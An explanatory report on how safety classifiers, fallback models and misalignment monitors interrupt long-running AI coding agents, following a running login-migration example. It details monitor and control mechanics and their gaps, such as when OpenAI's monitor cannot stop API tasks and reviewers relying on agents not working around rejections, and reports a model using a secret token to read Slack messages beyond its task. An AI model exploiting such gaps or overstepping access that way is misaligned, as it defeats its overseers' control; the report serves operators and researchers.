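# Safety classifiers and model fallback in long-running AI agents

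## What happens when a safety classifier interrupts an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by reading files, running commands and searching the web. It may work for hours on a single instruction. A safety classifier is an automated check that scores text for a prohibited category of content, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and can block it. Anthropic and OpenAI both run classifiers on their most capable models. When a classifier flags a request or response as falling in a prohibited category, some systems stop, and others hand the task to a less capable model. In a long run, the agent itself writes much of the text that the classifier checks, so the classifier can flag text that no person wrote.

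Suppose a developer asks a coding agent one evening to move a company's login system to a new software library, then goes home. The agent reads the old code, edits files and runs tests. On its 140th call to the model, it writes a test to confirm that the new login form rejects hostile input. The test has to contain such input, so it includes a string that attackers use to trick databases, along with a comment about bypassing authentication. A classifier flags the test, and the primary model, which the developer selected, stops. A weaker fallback model takes over and finishes the task by morning.

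Nobody in this story attacked anything, and classifiers can interrupt real work that has even less to do with security. According to Anthropic's figures, cybersecurity safeguards lowered Claude Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, by 5.1 points. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) describes the tasks as having no cybersecurity in them.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs on. The software around the model first assembles the context, which is everything the model receives on a call: standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, details of the working folder and the user's request. The model then returns either a final message for the user, which ends the cycle, or a tool call, which is a structured request for the software to do something, such as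 run a command. If the model returns a tool call, the software carries it out, adds the call and its result to the context, and sends the whole context back to the model. One message from a user can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

The context therefore grows with every step, and each version begins with the previous one unchanged. In the login job, a line the agent wrote on call 10 goes back to the model on each of the next 130 calls. This matters for classifiers because the checks on Anthropic's Fable models cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, as its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains.

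A model can take in only so much text at once. When the context passes a set length, Codex compacts it by replacing the old history with a much shorter stand-in, originally a plain summary, and the agent carries on from there. Compaction makes very long runs possible. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that US government testers saw one Codex model still making progress on hard security problems after 50 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) and tens of hours of work. But compaction loses detail. A model that takes over afterward gets the stand-in and whatever is on disk, and it cannot look back at the original exchange.

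Agents also start subagents, each of which does one part of a larger task, with its own loop and context, and reports back. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes runs that last for days and coordinate hundreds of subagents, sometimes more than a thousand. A classifier can flag one subagent while the rest carry on. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that on Fable 5, only the agent that received the block moved to the weaker model. Two models can therefore end up working on the same job at once.

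### A model's refusal and a classifier's block

Companies train models to decline some requests, which the models do in their own words. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse help with destructive actions on other people's systems and, for riskier questions with legitimate uses, to give the most helpful answer that leaves out the dangerous part. An agent can often continue its task after this kind of refusal because the model that refuses has the context of the whole task and can explain the problem, skip the step or propose a substitute.

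A classifier block comes from outside the model. GPT-5.3-Codex has a two-tier monitor. A fast classifier first decides whether text concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model determines which category of risk the text belongs to, if any, and whether the user may see it. Anthropic's Opus 5 also uses two stages, but its first is a probe that reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) on every request and passes anything suspicious to the second stage, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. In both designs, the first check uses little compute and covers all traffic, so the more compute-intensive second check only has to run on a small share of it.

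The software that runs the loop has to distinguish a model's own refusal from a classifier block, and Anthropic's guidance on this is not entirely consistent. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes the model's own refusal as ordinary text and a classifier block as a response with the stop reason "refusal". Bricken and colleagues, writing about Fable 5, give both the same stop reason and point to an extra field that names the classifier category.

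The effect of an interruption also depends on when it happens. If a classifier blocks a call before the model produces anything, the software gets back an empty answer. A classifier can also interrupt during streaming, while the answer is arriving a few words at a time. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* advises developers to discard the partial text unless a fallback model continues it. An agent's partial answer may contain an incomplete tool call, which no program can execute. Checks that run after the response cannot stop it, but they can affect what the account may do next. OpenAI counts flags against each account over time and can warn, restrict or ban the user. It also monitored its own staff's use of Codex after the fact, and conceded in February 2026 that such monitoring did not protect against harm well enough to serve as a formal safeguard.

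Input and output checks are fairly distinct for a chatbot, but they overlap in an agent loop because the output of one call becomes input to the next. The test the agent writes on call 140 is checked as output on that call and, if it passes, checked again as input on call 141.

A classifier can raise a false alarm on harmless work, like the login test, or miss harmful text. Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Lowering the score at which the classifier flags something raises recall and usually reduces precision. OpenAI openly favored recall, so much so that only 24.1% of the reasoning monitor's flags on model responses were correct in a deliberately difficult test. Even so, testers acting as attackers spent 2,151 hours looking for missed detections and found 132 that expert reviewers confirmed.

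### Four responses to a flag

The simplest response is to refuse. The call ends, and whatever happens next is up to the developer's software.

A system can instead pause and wait for a person. In Anthropic's apps, if the user has turned off automatic model switching, the conversation waits until the user edits the message or sends it to a weaker model. For agents with access to sensitive tools, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* recommends that the developer's software hold ambiguous or high-risk actions for human approval and block them if no reviewer is available. Pausing is probably the safest way to handle a doubtful flag, but a job that starts at six in the evening may make no progress until morning.

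The system can also delay the answer while another automated check runs. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes this arrangement. The answer goes ahead if the second check clears it, and otherwise the product may withhold it. A false alarm that the second check catches only delays the answer, and the primary model keeps the task. In June 2026 OpenAI also showed some users a notice offering a retry on a faster and possibly less capable model, which combines delay with the last of the four responses.

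When a classifier flags a request, the system can fall back to a less capable model, which answers in place of the primary one. This keeps the run going whether or not the flag was correct, and the system doesn't have to determine which.

### Why hand the work to a weaker model?

The case for fallback rests on the idea that the danger of a request depends on which model answers it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it was concerned about uplift, meaning help toward serious harm that an attacker could not have found elsewhere, such as through a search engine. A model that is much better at finding and exploiting software flaws offers more uplift than its predecessor on the same question. Anthropic therefore sets safeguards for each model according to its capability, and may let an older model answer a request that it won't let Fable answer. Most people whose ordinary technical work triggers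 a flag want nothing dangerous, and the older model can still help them. Anthropic called this a far better experience than an outright refusal.

A simplified model, with invented numbers, shows how fallback changes the decision to flag. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *H* the harm avoided by keeping it from the primary model, and *C* the cost to a legitimate user of not getting the primary model's answer. Intervening is worthwhile when

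*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

Suppose *H* is 99 and *C*, the loss to a legitimate user from an outright refusal, is 1. The system should then intervene whenever *p* exceeds 1%. If a weaker model can supply three quarters of the lost value, *C* drops to 0.25 and the cut-off falls to about 0.25%. Fallback justifies more false alarms because it reduces the loss from each one. Anthropic's choices at launch fit this logic. It tuned the classifiers cautiously and sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model, while reporting that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered any safeguard.

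Results from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of agent tasks, suggest that a weaker model can still get work done after a switch. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, and that the pass rate was 17.6% where its safeguards diverted responses to Claude Opus 4.8. The two groups contain different tasks, so the gap is not a clean measure of how much the switch lowered performance.

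The other half of the argument, that the fallback model lacks the hazardous capability, is overstated, since the model only has less of it. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards because it can also do damage, and paddo reads Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 as showing that every successful break in the company's attack tests ran on the fallback model. The argument also doesn't cover every kind of flag, since Anthropic blocks attempts to extract a model's private reasoning without switching to a fallback.

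Another problem with *C* is that it covers more when the user is an agent. In a chat, it is the difference between a better answer and a worse one, but in the login job it also includes any damage the hand-over does to the unfinished work from 139 calls.

### From streaming refusals to fallback

Anthropic introduced streaming refusals with its Claude 4 models in 2025. In September, it told developers that a blocked response would initially come with no explanatory message, and that they had to remove or change the refused turn before continuing. By October, Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons* suggested that developers who met frequent refusals on Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.1 try the older Sonnet 4, a manual form of fallback. OpenAI automated fallback in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes classifiers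 that looked for suspicious activity and rerouted high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2. Affected users could regain the stronger model by verifying their identity. At first, only a test version of the Codex command-line program notified users of the switch, and OpenAI promised to extend the notice to its other products within days.

Claude Fable 5 launched on June 9, 2026 with fallback as a central part of its safeguards. Requests flagged for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities went to Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic made an exception for requests about building frontier language models. The system card, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026), described safeguards that would make Fable less effective, for instance by modifying the prompt, without switching models or informing the user. Developers objected,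 and two days after launch Anthropic apologized and replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible fallback (WinBuzzer, 2026). Fable 5.2, released in November, still uses fallback, with requests flagged for cybersecurity going to Opus 4.8 and those flagged for biology going to Opus 5.

### When nobody is there to rephrase

When a classifier blocks a chat message, the user can edit the message or narrow the request and try again, as Anthropic and OpenAI both suggest. But Anthropic has promoted Fable 5 for long projects that run "potentially overnight", according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), and OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes models that work alone for hours or even days. During those runs, there may be nobody available to revise the request, so the software has to decide what to do next.

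The agent first has to detect the block. Anthropic returns a classifier block as a successful response, so monitoring that counts errors will miss it. An empty response also contains no tool call, and a loop like Codex's treats a response without a tool call as the end of the task. A carelessly written agent could therefore report at call 140 that the login job is finished.

Even when the software detects the block, it has no obviously good way to respond. Sending the same request to the same model usually triggers another block because, as Bricken and colleagues point out, the flagged text is still in the conversation history. Anthropic's streaming guidance is to remove or rephrase the flagged turn, or to clear the history. In this example, the flagged turn is a security test that the login system needs, and clearing the history would delete the agent's record of what it has done and why.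 Switching to the fallback model lets the job continue, but the software then needs a rule for when, if ever, to switch back to the original model.

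## What do deployed agent systems do when a classifier fires?

The product the agent runs in and a few settings determine what happens to the login job after the flag on call 140. The same model can finish the job overnight under one configuration and stop until morning under another. Anthropic and OpenAI changed their rules several times during 2026, so dates and version numbers matter.

### Anthropic's API

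Developers who build their own agents reach the model through an API, an interface that lets one program request work from another. Anthropic's classifier blocks reach the developer's software as successful replies, with HTTP status 200 and the stop reason "refusal". A separate field gives the category of the flag, for which Anthropic uses five names:

- "cyber" covers work such as writing malware or exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw.
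- "bio" covers dangerous laboratory methods and similar help with biology.
- "frontier_llm" covers help with building competing AI models.
- "reasoning_extraction" covers requests that the model reproduce its private reasoning.
- "general_harms" covers other areas that Anthropic's usage policy restricts.

The category can also be empty if a refusal fits none of these. A program that looks only for a category name will miss some refusals, so the developer's software has to check the stop reason.

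Developers sometimes tell an agent to keep a running log of its thinking, or to fill in a "reasoning" field with each tool call. Anthropic lists both among the common causes of refusals in the reasoning category. The instruction may be in a tool description that somebody else wrote. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for this category, so the developer has to find the instruction and change it.

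For the other categories, the developer decides what happens next. Anthropic's own apps switch models automatically, but the API does nothing after a refusal unless the developer has turned fallback on. The simplest way to turn it on is to add a "fallbacks" parameter to the call. Anthropic still labels this feature a beta, and the current version is dated July 1, 2026. When the parameter is set to "default", the API reruns a flagged request on the model Anthropic recommends for that category, if there is one.

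The developer can instead name up to three fallback models. Suppose the list contains two, A and B. If a classifier flags the primary model's call, the API sends the same request to A. If A's own safeguards also block the request, the API tries B. If B refuses too, the developer's software receives B's refusal, and the agent is in the same position as it would be without any fallback. The software makes one call and gets one reply, which names the model that answered and marks each point where the output switches from one model to another.

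The fallback chain can also fail because a model in it is overloaded or has reached its rate limit, which caps how many requests an account can send in a given period. Without trying that model, the API returns the preceding refusal and the name of a model that the software could call directly. Anthropic advises developers to base the fallback model's limits on the number of refusals they expect, but that number is hard to estimate for a large run. If several hundred subagents read the same file and a classifier flags it, their requests all reach the fallback model at about the same time, and some may come back as refusals only because the others used up the limit.

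Only a classifier flag starts the fallback chain, so if the primary model is overloaded, the API returns the overload error to the developer unchanged.

The "fallbacks" parameter doesn't work for Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small, fast model, or for batch jobs, in which a developer submits many requests together. It also doesn't apply to model calls made by a tool. If the login agent uses a tool that asks another model to review its code, that call needs its own fallback setting, and so does any code that resends requests after an error. To catch missing settings, Anthropic suggests logging each refusal and each answer from a fallback model, then comparing the two counts over time. A widening gap means that more refusals are getting no answer from a fallback model.

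### Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs the agent loop for the developer and by default switches models automatically when a classifier fires. The fallback model depends on the model the user selected and the category of the flag. The following table combines the rules in Anthropic's *Model configuration* with those on the help page for Fable 5.2, the newest Fable model. Anthropic lists the same fallback models for Fable 5.2 as for its predecessors.

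| Selected model | After a cybersecurity flag | After a biology flag |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, 5.1 or 5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | Refusal, no fallback |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Sonnet 5 | Refusal, no fallback |

The differences come from Anthropic's policy of matching each model's safeguards to its abilities. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 at long biological research projects, so its biology safeguards are similar to those of Opus 4.8. Handing its biology requests to Opus 4.8 would therefore achieve little. Opus 5 also takes over when a classifier flags a request to Fable or Opus 5.5 as work on frontier language models, because Opus 5 has no classifier for that category.

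If the login job runs on Fable 5.2, Claude Code repeats call 140 on Opus 4.8, puts a notice in the transcript and continues the session on Opus 4.8 until someone switches it back. It also keeps the effort level, which controls how much reasoning a model does. Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort and Opus 4.8 to high, but if Opus 4.8 takes over from Opus 5.5 at medium, it also runs at medium. The weaker model may therefore reason less than it would have if the user had selected it from the start.

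Claude Code introduced these category rules in version 2.1.219. Before that, it sent every flagged request on Fable 5 to the default Opus model, whatever the category, and had no fallback for Opus 5.

A company's own restrictions can disable the switch to a fallback model. Administrators can limit employees to an approved list of models, and Claude Code checks the fallback model against that list. If the list includes only the newest models, it excludes Opus 4.8, and a cybersecurity flag then ends in an error. The switch can also fail when Claude is used through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services, which have their own names for the models. If Claude Code can't identify both the primary and the fallback model, the request ends in a refusal.

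Users who want to decide for themselves can choose "Ask each time". Claude Code then pauses at a flag, as Anthropic's other apps do when automatic switching is off. The first time a flag would cause a switch, Claude Code may also ask the user to choose a general policy, which it saves for later sessions.

The saved answer also applies in Claude Code's non-interactive mode, in which a script starts the agent and no prompt can appear. If the user chose "Ask each time", a classifier flag in this mode ends the turn with a refusal. A developer who picked that option to monitor model changes may find that the login job stopped overnight at call 140. With automatic switching, the job would have continued on Opus 4.8.

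It's less clear what happens in an interactive session when the user is away. Anthropic's description of the prompt about flags gives no deadline, so the session may wait for the user to return. A different prompt, which asks for consent to extra charges on Fable, has a default deadline of five minutes in background sessions, after which Claude Code ends the turn.

### When the flag hits a subagent

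When a classifier flags a Claude Code subagent's request, the subagent never pauses to ask the user whether to switch models. If the user chose automatic switching, or hasn't chosen yet, the request runs again on the fallback model and the main session keeps its own model. If the user chose "Ask each time", the subagent fails. The agent that started it receives the refusal message and an error saying that the subagent ended early, and has to decide what to do about the unfinished work. The subagent also fails if no fallback model is available, regardless of the user's choice. Before version 2.1.318, a subagent switched whenever it could, even if the user had asked to approve each change.

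Suppose the login agent starts three subagents to update the form, convert the database code and write the security tests. Under automatic switching, if the classifier flags the tests, Opus 4.8 writes them and the other two subagents stay on Fable. Under "Ask each time", the main agent is told that the subagent writing the tests failed. It might start a replacement, leave out the tests or write them itself. In that last case, the same hostile strings enter its context, and the next flag may stop the main session.

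A model switch in the main session can also affect subagents, because some inherit the model the session is using when they start. Anthropic describes this for manual changes, and an automatic switch should have the same effect. One flag on the main agent could therefore move much of the later work to the weaker model.

The documentation also doesn't specify whether anyone is notified when a subagent switches models, though it describes a notice for switches in the main conversation. The main agent could receive tests from Opus 4.8 and treat them as Fable's work.

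### GPT-5.6 and the additional check

When a classifier fires in GPT-5.6, OpenAI's system delays the answer and leaves any change of model to the user. The GPT-5.6 family includes Sol, Terra and the less capable Luna, and OpenAI first deployed the mechanism on Sol and Terra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how it works. Classifiers track the model's internal activations as it writes. If the activations suggest that harmful content may be coming, the system stops sending text to the user until a separate check has examined it.

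The faster model that OpenAI offered in its June 2026 notice is Luna, which doesn't go through this procedure. The model changes only if the user accepts the offer. In an unattended run nobody accepts it, so the login job stays with the primary model and waits for the check. OpenAI doesn't specify how long the wait lasts. If the check wrongly upholds the flag, the user sees a message that the content can't be shown, and no other model takes over.

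After many requests that look risky, OpenAI may temporarily run the additional check on every request to Sol and Terra from that account, which can delay even requests unrelated to cybersecurity or biology. New risky activity extends the period. Because an agent makes so many calls, a single job full of security tests might slow down its owner's other work with these models. OpenAI later extended the checks to ChatGPT, where activity in Codex can also affect the same person's chats.

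Developers who use the API may get a similar delay. If OpenAI suspects a user of abuse, it can hold back a streaming response while it checks it. If the response fails the check, the request stops and no text appears. When suspicious cybersecurity traffic passes a set threshold, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to a model, and calls to that model then return the error code "cyber_policy". This is worse for an agent than one blocked response because its next call to the same model also fails.

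### GPT-6 Astra's pauses and stops

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned that extra safety checks on GPT-6 Astra could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and tasks that don't appear to involve cybersecurity. The warning came two days before the model's release on September 3, 2026. GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

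Astra has the same hold-and-check system as GPT-5.6. OpenAI also makes Astra itself refuse a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it considers higher risk. Like fallback, this takes some abilities away from the user, but the same model keeps the task and its history.

OpenAI also added a misalignment monitor, which checks for signs that an agent is acting outside its user's instructions, for example by deleting data that the user didn't ask it to delete or by sending private files elsewhere. It isn't a safety classifier in this report's sense, because the topic of the work may be completely ordinary, but it can interrupt a long run in much the same way. According to OpenAI, the monitor reviews the agent's actions and chain of thought (the reasoning that the model writes before it acts), along with the conversation's inputs and outputs, so much of what it reads is the agent's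 own text.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that the monitor covers all tool use by Astra outside the company, and that this takes significant compute. The system card lists Chat Completions as an exception, an API on which Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time.

The agent keeps working while the monitor checks its actions. This avoids a delay at every step, but the agent may have finished a harmful action by the time the monitor detects it. If the login agent deletes a table of user accounts, pausing the agent a minute later doesn't restore the table.

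When a monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to open a page of the monitor's findings. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* tells users to compare these findings with what they wanted and with the agent's recent actions, and to leave the task stopped if they can't tell whether continuing is appropriate. If they let the task continue, the monitor stays on and can pause it again. Some tasks can't resume, including some on mobile devices and some for customers whose data OpenAI has agreed not to retain.

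On OpenAI's API, the task stops. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* says that a request blocked before streaming is refused with HTTP status 403 and the code "misalignment_policy_violation". Ordinary error monitoring will catch this, whereas it would miss Anthropic's status 200. But a program that automatically retries after errors would go against OpenAI's instruction not to retry the blocked workflow. The developers' software should instead stop sending out actions, preserve the records and show the error to whoever is responsible for the task. There is no general way to resume the conversation.

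The monitor can automatically stop an API task only if OpenAI can recognize which later calls belong to it. OpenAI can do this if the developer's software uses stored reasoning, OpenAI's compaction or a WebSocket, which is a connection that stays open between calls. Without any of these, the monitor still checks requests and can send alerts, but it doesn't stop the agent automatically. Two agents could therefore take the same destructive action and only one would be stopped, because their developers chose different ways to maintain the conversation, possibly for reasons unrelated to safety.

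Developers can have alerts sent to their own servers, but an alert doesn't prove that the agent has stopped. Each alert leads to a record with a field showing whether OpenAI managed to register a block. Even if it did, the developer still has to check the task itself.

In OpenAI's description, when the monitor fires, the system asks the user, who knows whether the agent had permission, rather than switching to a weaker model. Fallback reduces danger when the concern is how much a model can do, but this monitor checks whether the agent stays within its instructions, and a less capable model isn't necessarily better at that. In OpenAI's comparison, the older GPT-5.6 Sol received more than twice as many serious misalignment flags as Astra.

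Serious flags were rare in the comparison. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its employees' use of Codex, had each model produce a new final turn for every task in a simulated environment, and ran its monitor on the results. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times at severity 3 or above, about once every 1,600 tasks, and Sol 73 times. Severity 3 means behavior that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. In one example, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages. Astra received less serious flags on 13.62% of tasks.

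These rates include both correct and incorrect flags on work by OpenAI's own staff, so they don't show how often the monitor wrongly interrupts a customer. Severity 4, the top level, is reserved for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. According to the system card, every severity 4 flag outside synthetic tests had been a false alarm.

Astra's other safeguards also block some legitimate work. SecureBio, an organization that tests biological safeguards, found that Astra with its safeguards allowed 95.3% of harmless biology requests and refused 82.9% of harmful ones, compared with 99% and 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both measures combine blocks with the model's own refusals, so they don't isolate the classifier's errors. The effect on security work is much larger. Under the standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that required a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates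 that a flaw is real. It completed 92% with Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access program for verified defenders. OpenAI restricts this work on purpose, so most of the gap is due to policy rather than error, but defenders without special access still can't use Astra for most of this work.

Codex also has a narrower check, Auto-review, that can block a single action without ending the task. A second model examines certain commands that would run outside the agent's sandbox, the restricted area in which it normally works. If the reviewer rejects a command, the agent receives the verdict and an instruction not to try anything substantially similar. It can then look for a safer way to finish the job. This keeps the primary model and its context in place, but it relies on the agent not to work around the rejection.

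### Refusals in a testing framework

The software between a model and its user can also affect what happens after a classifier fires. Researchers use Inspect, a framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), to run agents through tasks and score them. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that Inspect records a refusal by one of Anthropic's classifiers as "content_filter". Researchers can list up to three fallback models, which Inspect passes to Anthropic's API. If the model runs through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, Inspect ignores the list and gives a warning.

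Without a fallback, Inspect treats the refusal as ordinary model output. One of its built-in agents retries three times by default and another doesn't retry at all. The unfinished task then goes to scoring and typically receives a zero, so a researcher could easily mistake the effect of a classifier for a lack of ability in the model.

Inspect has a setting that turns refusals into errors. By default, the first error ends the whole evaluation, so researchers who want the remaining tasks to run must change a second setting. An agent's code can also hide the error by catching every exception and continuing. Fallback avoids a zero score for the refusal, but the resulting score partly reflects another model's work. Inspect therefore logs each switch between models and counts the switches for every task to let researchers analyze the mixed runs separately.

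It is unclear whether someone diagnosing these switches can see the category of the original refusal. UK AISI writes that Anthropic's API doesn't report it once a fallback model has answered, but Anthropic includes it in the marker it places at the hand-over.

### Who decides, who finds out and what continues

For an unattended job, the biggest difference is whether the system needs a person before it can continue. Claude Code with automatic switching can continue without one if the fallback model is available and accepts the request. GPT-5.6 can too, if its additional check clears the text. Astra's misalignment monitor can leave a job waiting all night because of a false alarm, but if the alarm is correct, the delay gives someone a chance to inspect the damage before the agent does more.

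| System and setting | Who decides what happens next | Who finds out | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API, no fallback | The developer's software | The developer's software, through the stop reason | Nothing, until the software acts |
| Anthropic's API, with fallback | Anthropic's routing or the developer's list of models | The developer's software, through the model name and hand-over marker | The same request on a fallback model |
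| Claude Code, automatic switching | Claude Code, using the category rules | The user, through a notice | The session, on the fallback model |
| Claude Code, "Ask each time" | The user | The user, through a prompt | Nothing until the user answers; in non-interactive mode, the turn ends |
| Claude Code subagent, automatic switching | Claude Code, using the category rules | Not specified | The subagent on the fallback model, and the main session on its own model |
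| Claude Code subagent, "Ask each time" | The agent that started it | The agent that started it, through an error | The main session, without the subagent |
| GPT-5.6 in Codex, additional check | A second automated check, unless the user chooses Luna | The user, through a notice | The primary model's answer, if the check clears it |
| Astra's misalignment monitor in Codex | The monitor pauses the task, and the user may be able to resume it | The user, through the findings where available | Nothing, until the user allows it |
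| Astra's misalignment monitor on the API, where it can stop tasks | The monitor | The developer's software, through an error and optional alerts | Nothing in that conversation |
| Inspect, default settings without fallback | The agent's retry setting | The researcher, through the log | Scoring, usually with a zero |

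## Why does an agent's own text set off a classifier, and how often?

By call 140 of the login job, the developer's words are a tiny share of the text the classifier checks. Suppose the developer's request is 100 tokens long, the standing instructions and tool descriptions take up 15,000, and each call adds 300 tokens of the agent's writing and 700 tokens of tool results. These numbers are invented, but the proportions are plausible. After 139 calls, the context holds about 154,000 tokens. The agent wrote 27% of them, tools returned 63%, and the developer typed less than 0.1%.

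An input check in an agent loop mostly covers files, tool results and the model's earlier output, whereas in a chat it mostly covers what the user typed. Anthropic runs the classifiers for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 on every request. It warns that, for both of these models and for Fable, content the user never typed can cause a fallback.

The system also checks the same text repeatedly, because each call resends everything before it. Over the whole login job, it would check about 12 million tokens of input, although the context never exceeds 155,000 tokens.

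### Four origins of a flag

The text that triggers a flag can come from the user's request, the workspace, content the agent fetched, or the agent's own output. The request is the easiest of these to deal with, because the user can reword it.

Workspace text can trigger a classifier before the user has asked for anything unusual. Claude Code's first request in a session includes the project's CLAUDE.md file, which holds standing instructions for the agent, and the git status, which lists changed files. Anthropic warns that this text alone can cause a fallback if the project contains security or biology material. Starting Claude Code with the "--safe-mode" option leaves out CLAUDE.md, connected tools and other customizations. If the flags then stop, one of those was probably responsible. Safe mode still sends the git status and directory names to the model, so the name of a folder called "exploits"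 would remain in the context.

Fetched content includes web pages, search results and documents from connected services. A stranger may have written it, and the developer may never see any of it. In principle, someone who wanted to interrupt other people's agents could put suspicious text on a page those agents are likely to open.

The agent's own output is harder to avoid because the agent works by writing plans, code, comments, file names and notes to itself, usually in wording no one specified. A progress note such as "auth bypass payloads all run" may only mean that the security tests ran.

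The login test shows how harmless code can set off a classifier. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity work into four groups for Fable's classifiers. It means to block prohibited uses, such as writing malware, and high-risk uses, such as breaking into systems. It also blocks a large share of low-risk uses, but it doesn't intend to block benign ones, which include secure coding and debugging. The login test is secure coding, but it contains an attack string and a comment about bypassing authentication, and authentication bypasses are on the high-risk list. Anthropic acknowledges that security professionals do high-risk work every day, and that their work differs from an attack in who does it and with what authorization. A line of test code doesn't show who wrote it or whether they were authorized, and an attacker's agent could write the same line.

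Text can also move between these origins. If the agent saves the test to disk and a later session opens the file, the agent's output has become workspace text. Anyone counting flags by origin would need a rule for classifying such text.

An agent's own text can trigger a classifier, but nobody outside the companies can say what share of flags it causes. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a count, and Anthropic's API gives a refusal's category and a short explanation without identifying the passage responsible.

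### How the classifiers developed

Anthropic's current classifiers descend from Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2025. The "constitution" is a written set of rules for which content is allowed, and developers use it to generate examples that train the classifier. Testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an early version without finding one method that drew detailed answers to all ten prohibited questions, but that version also refused far too many harmless requests. A later version was more practical but, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), still refused 0.38% of production traffic and increased computation by 23%.

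The 2025 system had one classifier for the input and another for the output. The output classifier scored the response as it streamed, so it could stop a harmful answer partway through, but its scores were based on incomplete text. In the login test, the hostile string comes just before the line stating that the form must reject it, so a classifier that stops the stream at the string never processes the explanation.

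The 2026 design scores an exchange, meaning the response together with the conversation that led to it. A list of temperatures and times is harmless in a bread recipe but may not be in an answer about chemical weapons, and only the conversation distinguishes the two. For an agent, the request to migrate a login system can make the login test look more ordinary, while 20 earlier tests that also contain attack strings can make it look more suspicious.

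The newer design also puts a cheap classifier in front of a more accurate and expensive one. Because the cheap classifier passes suspicious exchanges on and refuses nothing itself, Anthropic explains, it can afford more false alarms. Suppose it escalates 5% of harmless exchanges and the stronger classifier wrongly upholds 1% of those. The false-alarm rate is then

0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or 0.05%.

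If the stronger classifier uses 20 times as much compute as the first one, the average per exchange is 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2 units, compared with 20 for running the stronger classifier on everything. These numbers are also invented. The 1% has to be measured on escalated exchanges, which are the difficult ones, because a classifier that does well on ordinary traffic may do much worse on them. The stronger classifier also can't catch harmful text that the first one misses, because that text is never escalated.

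Some false alarms are intentional. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the company blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and the login test may well have fallen inside it.

### Why sending the request again rarely works

If the classifier flagged the input, a second attempt gives it the same files, results and messages to check, and will usually fail too.

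The chances are probably a little better if the classifier stopped the output. The developer's software discards the partial answer, so the flagged test isn't in the history, and the model may word it differently next time. But the context still calls for a security test, so the new one will probably resemble the old one.

Fallback can put the flagged text into the conversation history. When a classifier interrupts a streaming answer, Anthropic's API gives the text written so far to the fallback model, which continues from it. The developer's software then keeps that text in the conversation. If the job later returns to the primary model, the classifier checks the same passage again, this time as input. Anthropic's help page for Fable warns that switching back may cause another fallback while the original request is still in the conversation. It suggests editing the previous message, but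 in an overnight run nobody is there to do that.

Anthropic designed its API to handle these repeats. After a fallback, the API usually sends later requests in the same conversation directly to the fallback model for about an hour, if those requests have fallback turned on. This avoids attempts that the classifier would probably block again.

Clearing the history removes the flagged text from the context but not from disk. If the agent saved the test or wrote a note about it, the text re-enters the context when the agent opens the file in a later session. Compaction could help by replacing the attack string with a summary, but it could make things worse if the summary contains a phrase like "wrote authentication bypass attacks".

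### From one call to a whole job

Let *p* be the probability that a classifier raises a false alarm on one harmless call. If calls were independent, the chance of completing *N* calls without a false alarm would be (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one would be

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

The following table gives the result for three rates.

| False-alarm rate per call | 100 calls | 140 calls | 2,000 calls |
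|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 4.9% | 6.8% | 63% |
| 0.38% | 32% | 41% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 63% | 76% | Over 99.9% |

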